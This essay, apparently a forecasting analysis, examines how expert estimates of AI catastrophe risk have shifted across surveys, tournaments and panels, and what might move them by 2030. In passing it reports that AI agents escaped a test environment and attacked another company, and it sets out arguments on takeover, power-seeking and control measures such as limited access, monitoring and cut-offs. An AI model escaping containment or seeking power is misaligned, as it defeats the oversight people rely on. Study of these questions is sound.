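Extending this trend to 2030 would be a mistake. The forecast date for human-level AI moved five years closer between the last two surveys, and at that rate respondents in December 2030 would place it in 2012. A consistent person's current probability also equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later (the martingale property), so if she expects to be more worried in 2030, she has a reason to be more worried now. A group can still drift in one direction for years, because its members may be slow to react or because new people join. An outsider may be able to predict that drift, but needs some reason to think that the slowness or the recruitment will continue.

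The surveys also covered specific dangers. The argument for an "intelligence explosion" holds that AI systems that take over AI research would speed up progress enormously. In 2016, half of the respondents put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 40% or lower. In 2024, AI Impacts asked how concerned people were about various scenarios over the next 30 years. It found that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were as concerned about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality. The figure was 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

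A person can be more concerned about a likely, moderate harm than about an unlikely, terrible one, so these percentages don't show that researchers think deepfakes are deadlier than a takeover. Answers also depend on the form of the question. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. Many researchers evidently give extinction a noticeable probability when asked about it, but don't bring it up themselves.

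They also disagree as much as ever about what to do. In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% said the current pace would, and 34% said slower progress would. Support for much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%.

### Changed minds and changed samples

AI Impacts recruits a new sample for each survey. The researchers who answered in 2024 gave higher probabilities than those who answered in 2023, but the series can't show whether any individual became more worried. Some people may have answered both surveys, but the field gains many new authors every year, and those who entered AI after ChatGPT may have different expectations from those who entered in 2010.

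AI Impacts also changed whom it surveyed. It invited authors from two machine-learning conferences for the first two rounds, then from six publications and conferences in 2023. The expected date of human-level AI also moved the most in that round. The 2024 survey used the same six sources, so the change from 2023 to 2024 is easier to interpret than the one before it. However, the response rate fell by a third between those two rounds. In 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

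A survey with a low response rate will exaggerate concern if worried researchers are more willing to answer it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that people underestimate how reliable the surveys are because they misunderstand the method. The researchers also found in 2023 that most groups had replied at similar rates. This is some reassurance, but they could only compare characteristics they could check for everyone they invited, and nobody knows how worried the people who never replied were. The survey could also understate concern, because researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented now that those companies publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

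A steady response bias distorts the measured change in opinion less than the measured level. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply in both 2023 and 2024, both medians would be too high, but the difference between them could still be roughly right. The trend becomes misleading when the bias changes, for instance because a year of frightening headlines makes worried researchers more likely to reply.

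Estimates of AI risk can depend strongly on who chooses to take part. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers. The audience's average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers, and its median was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5%. The wording was slightly different and the event took place more than two years after the survey, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that the audience was also self-selected. AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues, in 2022, got a lower median than its own, 2%, from a similar question.

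Interviews with insiders have the same selection problem. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published conversations with 12 current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and another at at least 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and that mostly people with something to say agreed to take part. Such interviews can explain why someone is worried, but forecasters shouldn't treat them as another data point in the survey series.

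The AI Impacts series also has no answers from 2025 or 2026. Its newest answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. A survey run today might give quite different figures.

### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament encouraged experts and superforecasters to change one another's minds. Its 169 participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing up the arguments on each side. They could win prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy. They could update their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

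The median forecasts for AI were as follows:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters, so replacing a few of the experts could have noticeably changed the first and third rows.

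The two groups remained far apart after months of argument. Teams disagreed over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any practical way to kill nearly everyone. In Hadshar's summary of the main arguments, sceptics said that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little from the enormous effort of reaching them. Others replied that there are many possible methods and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. The 2023 adversarial collaboration later gave 22 people perhaps 50 to 100 hours each to discuss such arguments, and its two sides also ended nearly as far apart as they began. Discussion alone is therefore unlikely to produce agreement by 2030.

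Events might shift opinion more. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. AGI here meant roughly AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much as if it did. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the median from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%. Across these questions, the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to a little over two.

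Much of the disagreement seems to be about when the danger would come. If AGI looks close in 2030, both groups should become more worried without either having persuaded the other, and the ratio between their risk estimates should shrink. The evidence is modest, since only 23 experts answered and the follow-up survey used a looser definition of extinction than the tournament did.

The two groups also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, or the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4% compared with 2.13%. They did think AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. Changes in experts' risk estimates may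 therefore affect their recommendations less than one would expect.

### The same people, asked twice

The first question that LEAP repeated was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists rated it on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

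LEAP first asked the question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The figures below cover only people who answered both times.

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' answers rose by an average of a fifth of a level. Across the matched participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The average understates how much individual answers changed, because the rises and falls mostly cancelled out.

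Superforecasters moved towards the experts, and the gap between the two groups' averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025 the largest share of superforecasters, 38%, thought "technology of the decade" the most likely outcome. By 2026 the largest share, 43%, chose "technology of the century". Nine months of watching AI develop seem to have brought superforecasters and experts closer on this question, whereas months of argument in 2022 failed to bring them closer on extinction. But impact is a much easier subject, and the result is little evidence of what either group thinks about danger, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to seize power could both choose Level 10.

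In LEAP's next survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the risk of a catastrophe, using the same threshold as the tournament but asking about slow and rapid AI progress separately. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if progress is slow, and 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 if it is rapid. Even the 10% for 2100 under rapid progress is lower than the 12% from the tournament's experts, who had not assumed any particular speed, so experts seem to have become less worried.

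LEAP's lower estimates are not good evidence that AI experts have lowered their estimates since the tournament. The tournament's AI experts were a small group who had volunteered for months of work on existential risk. LEAP's panel is much broader, and many of its members may have had lower estimates all along.

The median rose across the AI Impacts surveys, but the samples changed. Estimates appear to fall between the tournament and LEAP, though the two groups were very different. The one comparison that follows the same people shows a small rise in expected impact. None of these sources tracks the same experts' estimates of catastrophe over time. If LEAP repeats its 2026 questions about catastrophe with the same scenarios, the answers of people who respond both times will show how their estimates changed. Until then, past changes in risk estimates are too poorly measured to support a forecast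 of a large change by 2030.

### A precedent from climate science

Climate scientists have a longer record of estimating one uncertain quantity, equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Some of them also predicted how much they would learn about it. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the sensitivity at between 1.5°C and 4.5°C.

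For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories of radiative forcing* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face and asked for probabilities rather than a single best guess. Ten of the 14 gave more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity was above 4.5°C. Most expected another 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly.

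The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, publishes a range that it considers at least 66% likely to contain the true value. It has changed like this:

| IPCC report | Likely range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2.0 to 4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| 2021 | 2.5 to 4.0°C | 1.5°C |

Three years after the interviews, the range was wider and identical to the one from 1979, which seemed to support the pessimists. Eight years later it was half as wide, because scientists had combined several kinds of evidence, including studies of clouds, the warming measured since the nineteenth century and traces of ancient climates. Researchers had learned a great deal, but the IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, the same as in 2007.

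Most of the 14 experts seem to have underestimated how much their field would learn, although the comparison isn't exact. They were describing their own uncertainty, whereas the IPCC's range is a committee's judgement, and the 20 years don't end until 2030. Their experience is a reason to doubt AI experts who are sure that little will be settled before 2030. It also suggests that uncertainty can grow just before a period of rapid learning, and that forecasters should predict the spread of opinion separately from its midpoint.

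The comparison is weak in other ways too. Climate sensitivity is a physical quantity that hardly changes while people study it, so a measurement from 1990 was still useful in 2021. The danger from AI depends on systems nobody has built yet and on what companies and governments decide to do, and researchers may learn little about one generation of systems from evidence about the previous one. Climate scientists also spent four decades estimating the same number under the same definition, while AI researchers have so far changed the question, the scenarios or the participants from one study to the next.

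## The view that worry will grow as the evidence arrives

People often become more worried about AI when they use a system that is clearly better than the last one. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes this happening after OpenAI released GPT-4, and he fears it will happen again with later models. A person has reason to revise her estimate of the risk if the new system is better than she expected, but she learns very little if she expected it to be that good. If she can foresee that the next system will frighten her, she should already be more worried today.

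Experts who have left foreseeable progress out of their estimates will probably account for it once they see it. This is the main reason to expect concern to rise by 2030, but it applies only if many experts are making this mistake. If experts took Carlsmith's advice and adjusted their estimates in advance, the predictable part of the rise would disappear.

### Knowing something without feeling it

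Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013. He came to find the argument strong enough to take seriously, but for years it didn't feel real. He pictured burnt cities when he thought about nuclear war and people coughing blood when he thought about pandemics, but he had no comparable picture of an AI catastrophe. He treated his calm as evidence against the argument, since a gut feeling can pick up on a mistake that careful reasoning has missed. He now gives that calm less weight.

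His reasons come partly from examples of war and death, where people's calm before they face a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. A recruit may honestly say that he expects the trenches to be terrible and some of his friends to die, and still be unprepared for it. Everyone knows they will die, but a patient who sees her own scans may feel she is learning it for the first time.

Carlsmith has caught himself doing the same with AI. He expected language models to improve quickly, but new ones still shook him when he tried them. In April 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated world like the computer game The Sims, where they held a Valentine's Day party. The paper made him feel that he was more likely to be living in a simulation, although the experiment fit what he already believed. A year earlier, he would have given a very high probability to seeing one like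 it.

He gives a numerical example with GPT-6, which was still a hypothetical model in 2023. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be:

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

From a distance, though, she doesn't realise how strongly she will react, and guesses 20% where she should have said 50%:

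0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 10% = 18%

Someone could exploit this inconsistency. She would agree today to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, where the ticket pays $100 after a catastrophe, because she expects to think it is worth $20. When the time comes, she will think it is worth $50. (Nobody could collect on such a bet, so it only illustrates the mistake.)

Carlsmith thinks his 5% estimate had this problem. He had given a 65% chance that developers would be able to build the relevant systems by 2070, so the estimate implied a risk of about 8% (5% ÷ 65%) once they could. But he didn't expect to feel 92% sure of safety when facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion.

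The argument depends on the later reaction being more accurate than the present one. A nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith says that whether to trust the later reaction is a judgement call. He usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and he would also defer to that self if it turned out to be calmer. This is the weakest step in the argument, because fear of a new machine may feel the same whether it is insight or phobia. But someone who only wants to predict expert opinion doesn't need to know which it is, since frightened experts will report higher risk estimates in both cases.

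### The average of your future beliefs

The mathematical part of the argument is the martingale property, which follows from the rules of probability. Suppose Maria puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at *p*, and by 2030 she will learn whether event E has happened.

1. A catastrophe must come either with E or without it, so *p* is the chance of "catastrophe and E" plus the chance of "catastrophe and no E".
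2. The chance of "catastrophe and E" is the chance of E multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if E happens. The same goes for "no E".
3. If Maria responds to evidence in the way she now thinks she should, those two conditional chances are what she will believe in 2030.
4. So *p* equals the average of her possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

The same steps work for any number of possible outcomes. She can still predict the direction of a change. If she is about to open the newspaper and is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, there is a 99% chance that her confidence will rise by one percentage point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99, so the average change is zero.

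The property also limits how likely she can think it is that she will become much more worried. Let *r* be the chance she gives to ever reaching some higher estimate *q*. Imagine that she writes down her estimate the first time it reaches *q*, or at the very end if it never does. What she writes down must average *p*. It is at least *q* in a fraction *r* of cases, and it can't be below zero in the others, so:

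*p* ≥ *r* × *q*, which means *r* ≤ *p* ÷ *q*

| Estimate today | Later estimate | Highest chance she can give to ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.00002% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The last row starts from a figure the philosopher David Thorstad once gave. He has since called it too generous, and he doubts that it makes sense to estimate AI risk this way.

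The limit is usually lower in practice, because these maximums assume that Maria's estimate falls to zero in every other case. If she is at 1% and expects to end up at 0.5% unless something alarming happens, she can give herself only about a 5% chance of reaching 10%. The same limit applies to pessimists. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If he is consistent, he can give himself at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

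Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should normally expect to become less worried over time, since evidence tends to favour the truth and she thinks a catastrophe probably won't happen. Carlsmith says that, given his 5% estimate, he should perhaps have expected the arguments for danger to look gradually weaker, and he doubts that he did.

He illustrates an important exception with an example from Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, which would raise your estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see one, which would lower it to zero. You can therefore expect to become more worried, though only by two percentage points, while still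 thinking you will probably survive.

Some experts' views on AI risk seem to depend on how fast AI progresses. The median LEAP expert's figures are 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. Someone who holds those figures and thinks rapid progress is 60% likely and slow progress 40% is at 6.8% overall, and will probably end up at 10%. If many experts think this way, the median could rise for years without anyone having made a mistake. But it would rise by only a few points, so a jump to 50% would need some other explanation.

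### Predicting yourself and predicting other people

The limit applies to Maria's forecasts of her own beliefs, because she can act today on whatever she expects to learn, but not to her forecasts of other people's beliefs. Suppose she puts the risk at 20% and her colleague Tom puts it at 1%. Tom can give at most a 10% chance that his own estimate will ever reach 10%. Maria can consistently give a 60% chance that it will do so by 2030, because she thinks he has overlooked something and will notice it.

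Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration forecast whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would, in 2030, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. The median was 0.38% in 2022. The sceptical group's median forecast gave a 5% chance that it would reach that threshold, and the concerned group's gave 30%.

A single consistent forecaster whose estimate is now 0.38% could give at most a 7.6% chance (0.38 ÷ 5) that it will reach 5%. The sceptical group gave a 5% chance, which is below that limit but already accounts for 0.25 of the 0.38 percentage points. In the other 95% of cases, a consistent forecaster who agreed with the group would expect her estimate to average no more than about 0.14%, less than half its current level.

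The concerned group's 30% is about four times the limit. A consistent forecaster who gave herself a 30% chance of reaching 5% would need to be at 1.5% or higher today. The concerned group therefore seems to believe either that the superforecasters' present estimate should be at least four times as high, or that the superforecasters will overreact. The first is more likely. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would respond, the median concerned participant would put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or unrecoverable collapse) at 28% if the superforecasters reached 5%, and at about 17% if they didn't. People who expected an overreaction would have little reason to become more worried themselves.

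The median sceptic would move to 1% in the first case and 0.02% in the second, a fiftyfold difference. Even the higher figure is well below what their fellow superforecasters would give for extinction alone.

A group's median can also exceed the limit when every member is consistent. Suppose three forecasters are all at 4%, and each will independently learn something that has a two-thirds chance of raising her estimate to 6% and a one-third chance of lowering it to zero. Each obeys the rule, since two-thirds of 6% is 4%, and no single person at 4% could give more than a 67% chance to reaching 6%. But the median will be 6% if at least two of them go up, and the chance of that is about 74%. In a large panel, the median would almost certainly rise. The concerned group's 30% therefore doesn't prove that anyone is inconsistent, though it is strong evidence of what its members think about superforecasters.

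### Do people change their minds too much?

One person's record rarely shows whether she is following the rule. A forecaster who goes from 1% to 10% may simply be the one in ten to whom that happens. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, designed a test that works without anyone having to judge what the evidence was worth. It compares two quantities as a person's probability π changes:

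- **Movement** is the sum of the squares of all the changes.
- **Uncertainty reduction** is π × (1 − π) at the start minus the same quantity at the end. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, and it is zero at 0% and 100%.

Movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average for a consistent person. If her probability changes once, from π to π′, movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to (2π − 1) × (π − π′). She knows the first factor before the new evidence arrives, and the second averages zero because of the martingale property, so the product averages zero.

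For example, someone watches two fair coin tosses and tracks the probability of two heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, her probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, her probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. This equals the drop in her uncertainty, which starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and ends at zero.

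Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so excess movement seems to be partly a personal trait.

This test will be hard to use on AI risk. When Carlsmith went from 5% to about 10%, his movement was only 0.0025, and his uncertainty grew from 0.0475 to 0.09. If most people with low estimates did the same, they would fail the test as a group, because a consistent person's uncertainty falls on average. But Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 1,200 changes the size of his. LEAP could combine the answers of hundreds of experts, but they all follow the same news, so one surprising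 month could push them in the same direction and make sensible people look inconsistent. Augenblick and Rabin also say that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one answer, which is the pattern Carlsmith predicts.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. News about AI contains a lot of weak evidence. In February 2026, when METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take a person 14.5 hours, a reader of the newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats* complained that people were making too much of a measurement that METR's own staff had called noisy. If experts react like the people studied, their risk estimates will change too much from month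 to month, but a decisive discovery about AI's aims would change them less than it should.

### What a stronger system shows

A sceptic can expect rapid progress and still see no reason to worry, because a system's abilities don't show that it has bad aims. In Carlsmith's six-premise argument, only the first premise is about whether highly capable systems can be built. With his original figures, becoming certain of that premise would raise his overall estimate of the risk from 5% to 7.7% if the other premises stayed the same. He later raised that estimate to above 10%, so he must have raised his probability for at least one other premise.

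Carlsmith replies that sceptics may find this position hard to keep. If a sceptic gave the new system better than even odds of being this impressive, seeing it should less than double her estimate. An estimate of 0.00002%, for example, would have to stay below 0.00004%. If she sees the system and feels that the risk might be 1%, then either her old estimate or her new feeling is wrong. Carlsmith says people should admit the mistake and move to the better number rather than hold their estimates down to look consistent.

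Participants in the 2023 study mostly agreed with the sceptics on this point. The median member of each group expected to learn almost nothing about the risk from finding out that AI could write academic review articles and top-ten apps on its own by 2030. But they were predicting their reactions to systems they hadn't seen, and Carlsmith distrusts that kind of prediction.

He is less concerned about estimates that go up and down. On some days he can't see how AI could turn out well, and on others the takeover story sounds too specific to believe. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are thinking about. A consistent person's estimate can also swing widely, as long as the possible future estimates average to the current one, but that person can't expect such swings to keep recurring. Someone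 at 20% can give at most a two-thirds chance to reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven-eighths chance to returning to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is below 0.5%.

A more basic objection is that these probabilities mean too little for this reasoning to apply. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, and a single figure would hide how little we know. An expert who thinks in ranges like this could narrow her range a great deal without breaking any rule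 about averages. But surveys still require one number, and Carlsmith's argument is a good reason to be suspicious if her number keeps rising.

Seeing more capable AI can also make people less worried. Carlsmith notes that people quickly get used to new abilities, and that a machine can seem less frightening once it exists in the ordinary world. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the 2023 study. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a 2026 forum post, describes that year's incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems as somewhat reassuring, because they made it seem more likely that the dangers will appear gradually and give people more chance to respond, though the overall estimate hardly changed.

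### Who expects more worry

In 2025 and 2026, the people closest to this view were mostly those who thought AI progress was speeding up. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he thinks present models carry little risk but worries about AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass people. He said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. Because that pace was a surprise, it can justify more worry even under Carlsmith's rule. Further progress at the speed Hubinger now expects would not, because his estimate should already include it. Carlsmith has also joined Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models, so the two men's views are not fully independent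 evidence of where the field is heading.

The policy analyst Dean Ball saw a similar change among influential Americans. In a comment reproduced in the newsletter *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* in 2026, he said many people whose opinions he watches had started to take AI progress seriously. He also expected them to go back to saying that AI was "hitting a wall" as soon as events gave them an excuse. If he is right, the results of an expert survey in 2030 could depend heavily on whether the previous few months brought an impressive model or a disappointing one.

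## The view that fear of AI takeover will fade

Some people expect AI to keep improving and still think the takeover model will lose support by 2030, for different reasons. Some forecasters distrust any prediction that depends on a long series of theoretical steps. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think institutions will take up AI slowly enough to stay in control of it. Others think developers can shape the aims of modern AI systems far more easily than older arguments assumed. A person can hold one of these views without the others. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, don't think anyone has solved alignment.

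### Distrust of long arguments

The sceptical group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, nine superforecasters and two experts, expected powerful AI. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Yet by the end of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.12%, compared with 20% in the concerned group.

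Moderate disagreements about each step of a long argument can produce a gap of this size. Suppose two people use a six-step argument like Carlsmith's. One gives each step a 76% chance, so her total is 0.76^6, or about 19%. The other gives each step 33%, so his total is about 0.13%. He thinks any one step could easily happen, but that all six together are very unlikely.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also make a danger look too small. Each of Carlsmith's premises assumes the earlier ones are true, and a forecaster who forgets this will choose probabilities that are too low. For example, if AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, a complete loss of control would be much more likely than it seems today. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

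The concerned group also had a shorter argument, which was that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Neither comparison fits AI closely, and the details of each can matter. For example, one member of the concerned group lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

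Sceptics also think killing everyone would be very hard, and some said an AI system would need strong physical as well as mental abilities to do severe damage. The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which wouldn't require reaching the last survivors. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The concerned group's figure was about 30 times the sceptics', compared with almost 170 times for existential catastrophe.

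Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The median sceptic thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant said 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of a terrible outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The sceptics therefore expect people to become less afraid of a catastrophe this century, but they don't think AI is harmless.

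The sceptics' prediction for 2030 follows from their preference for demonstrations over theory. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming development by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. She therefore sees an 80% chance that her estimate will fall by more than half. If most forecasters think like her and nothing alarming happens, their median estimate will fall too.

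The sceptics also said what would change their minds, and their most informative questions concerned new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. They made their forecasts three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some sceptics outside the group have since denied that the attack is a sign of existential danger. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford University, told Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (2026) that he puts extinction by AI in the same category as a hostile alien landing. He thinks people fear it mainly because of science fiction. He has also argued that AGI may already be here, so his view doesn't rest on underrating the technology.

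Two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental disaster are only a little more worried in *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026). They claim no special knowledge of AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though they accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. But the takeover model requires only a system that plans well in pursuit of a flawed objective, and a person can believe such a system could exist while thinking it would have no inner life.

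### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. They describe what they think is the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and they exclude military AI from their analysis.

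"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates four stages that people often lump together as AI progress. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn those methods into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and then use spreads through society as organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

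Safety concerns slow adoption further wherever mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it had been trained on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was useless for warning doctors about patients they hadn't yet diagnosed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect experiences like this to keep hospitals, courts and regulators cautious.

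Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about takeover depends on separating capability from power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world around it. An AI system might be able to run a bank better than any banker, but it has no power over the bank until someone gives it access to the accounts. People who fear a takeover doubt that anyone can keep highly capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make the systems' aims safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power. They want companies to give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. They think the market will encourage this, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

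They also deny that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. They make two testable predictions: AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For the second, they don't count experiments in which an AI talks people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. The persuasion prediction matters more for takeover, because a system that could talk its overseers into anything would weaken every control that depends on them.

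The concerned side disputes nearly all of this. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues against six of the essay's claims, including that adoption will be slow, that progress has speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment. In a similar dispute, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if this continues, AI will at some point surpass people. This answers Pinker's doubt about whether intelligence can be compared, but leaves open how quickly a very intelligent system could run the experiments it needs, which is the limit Narayanan and Kapoor rely on most.

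People can also accept the economic half of the argument and still worry about danger. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI is affecting jobs slowly, but expects it to become dangerous quickly in many fields, citing cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Its subtitle is a call not to skip "the hard work of AI governance". Thompson's objection is serious because criminals can use AI without waiting for hospitals and banks to reorganise.

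### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

In September 2026 the two reviewed their record in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter of the same name. They admitted three mistakes:

- They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a system.
- They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.
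- They had underrated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so how fast it could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity.

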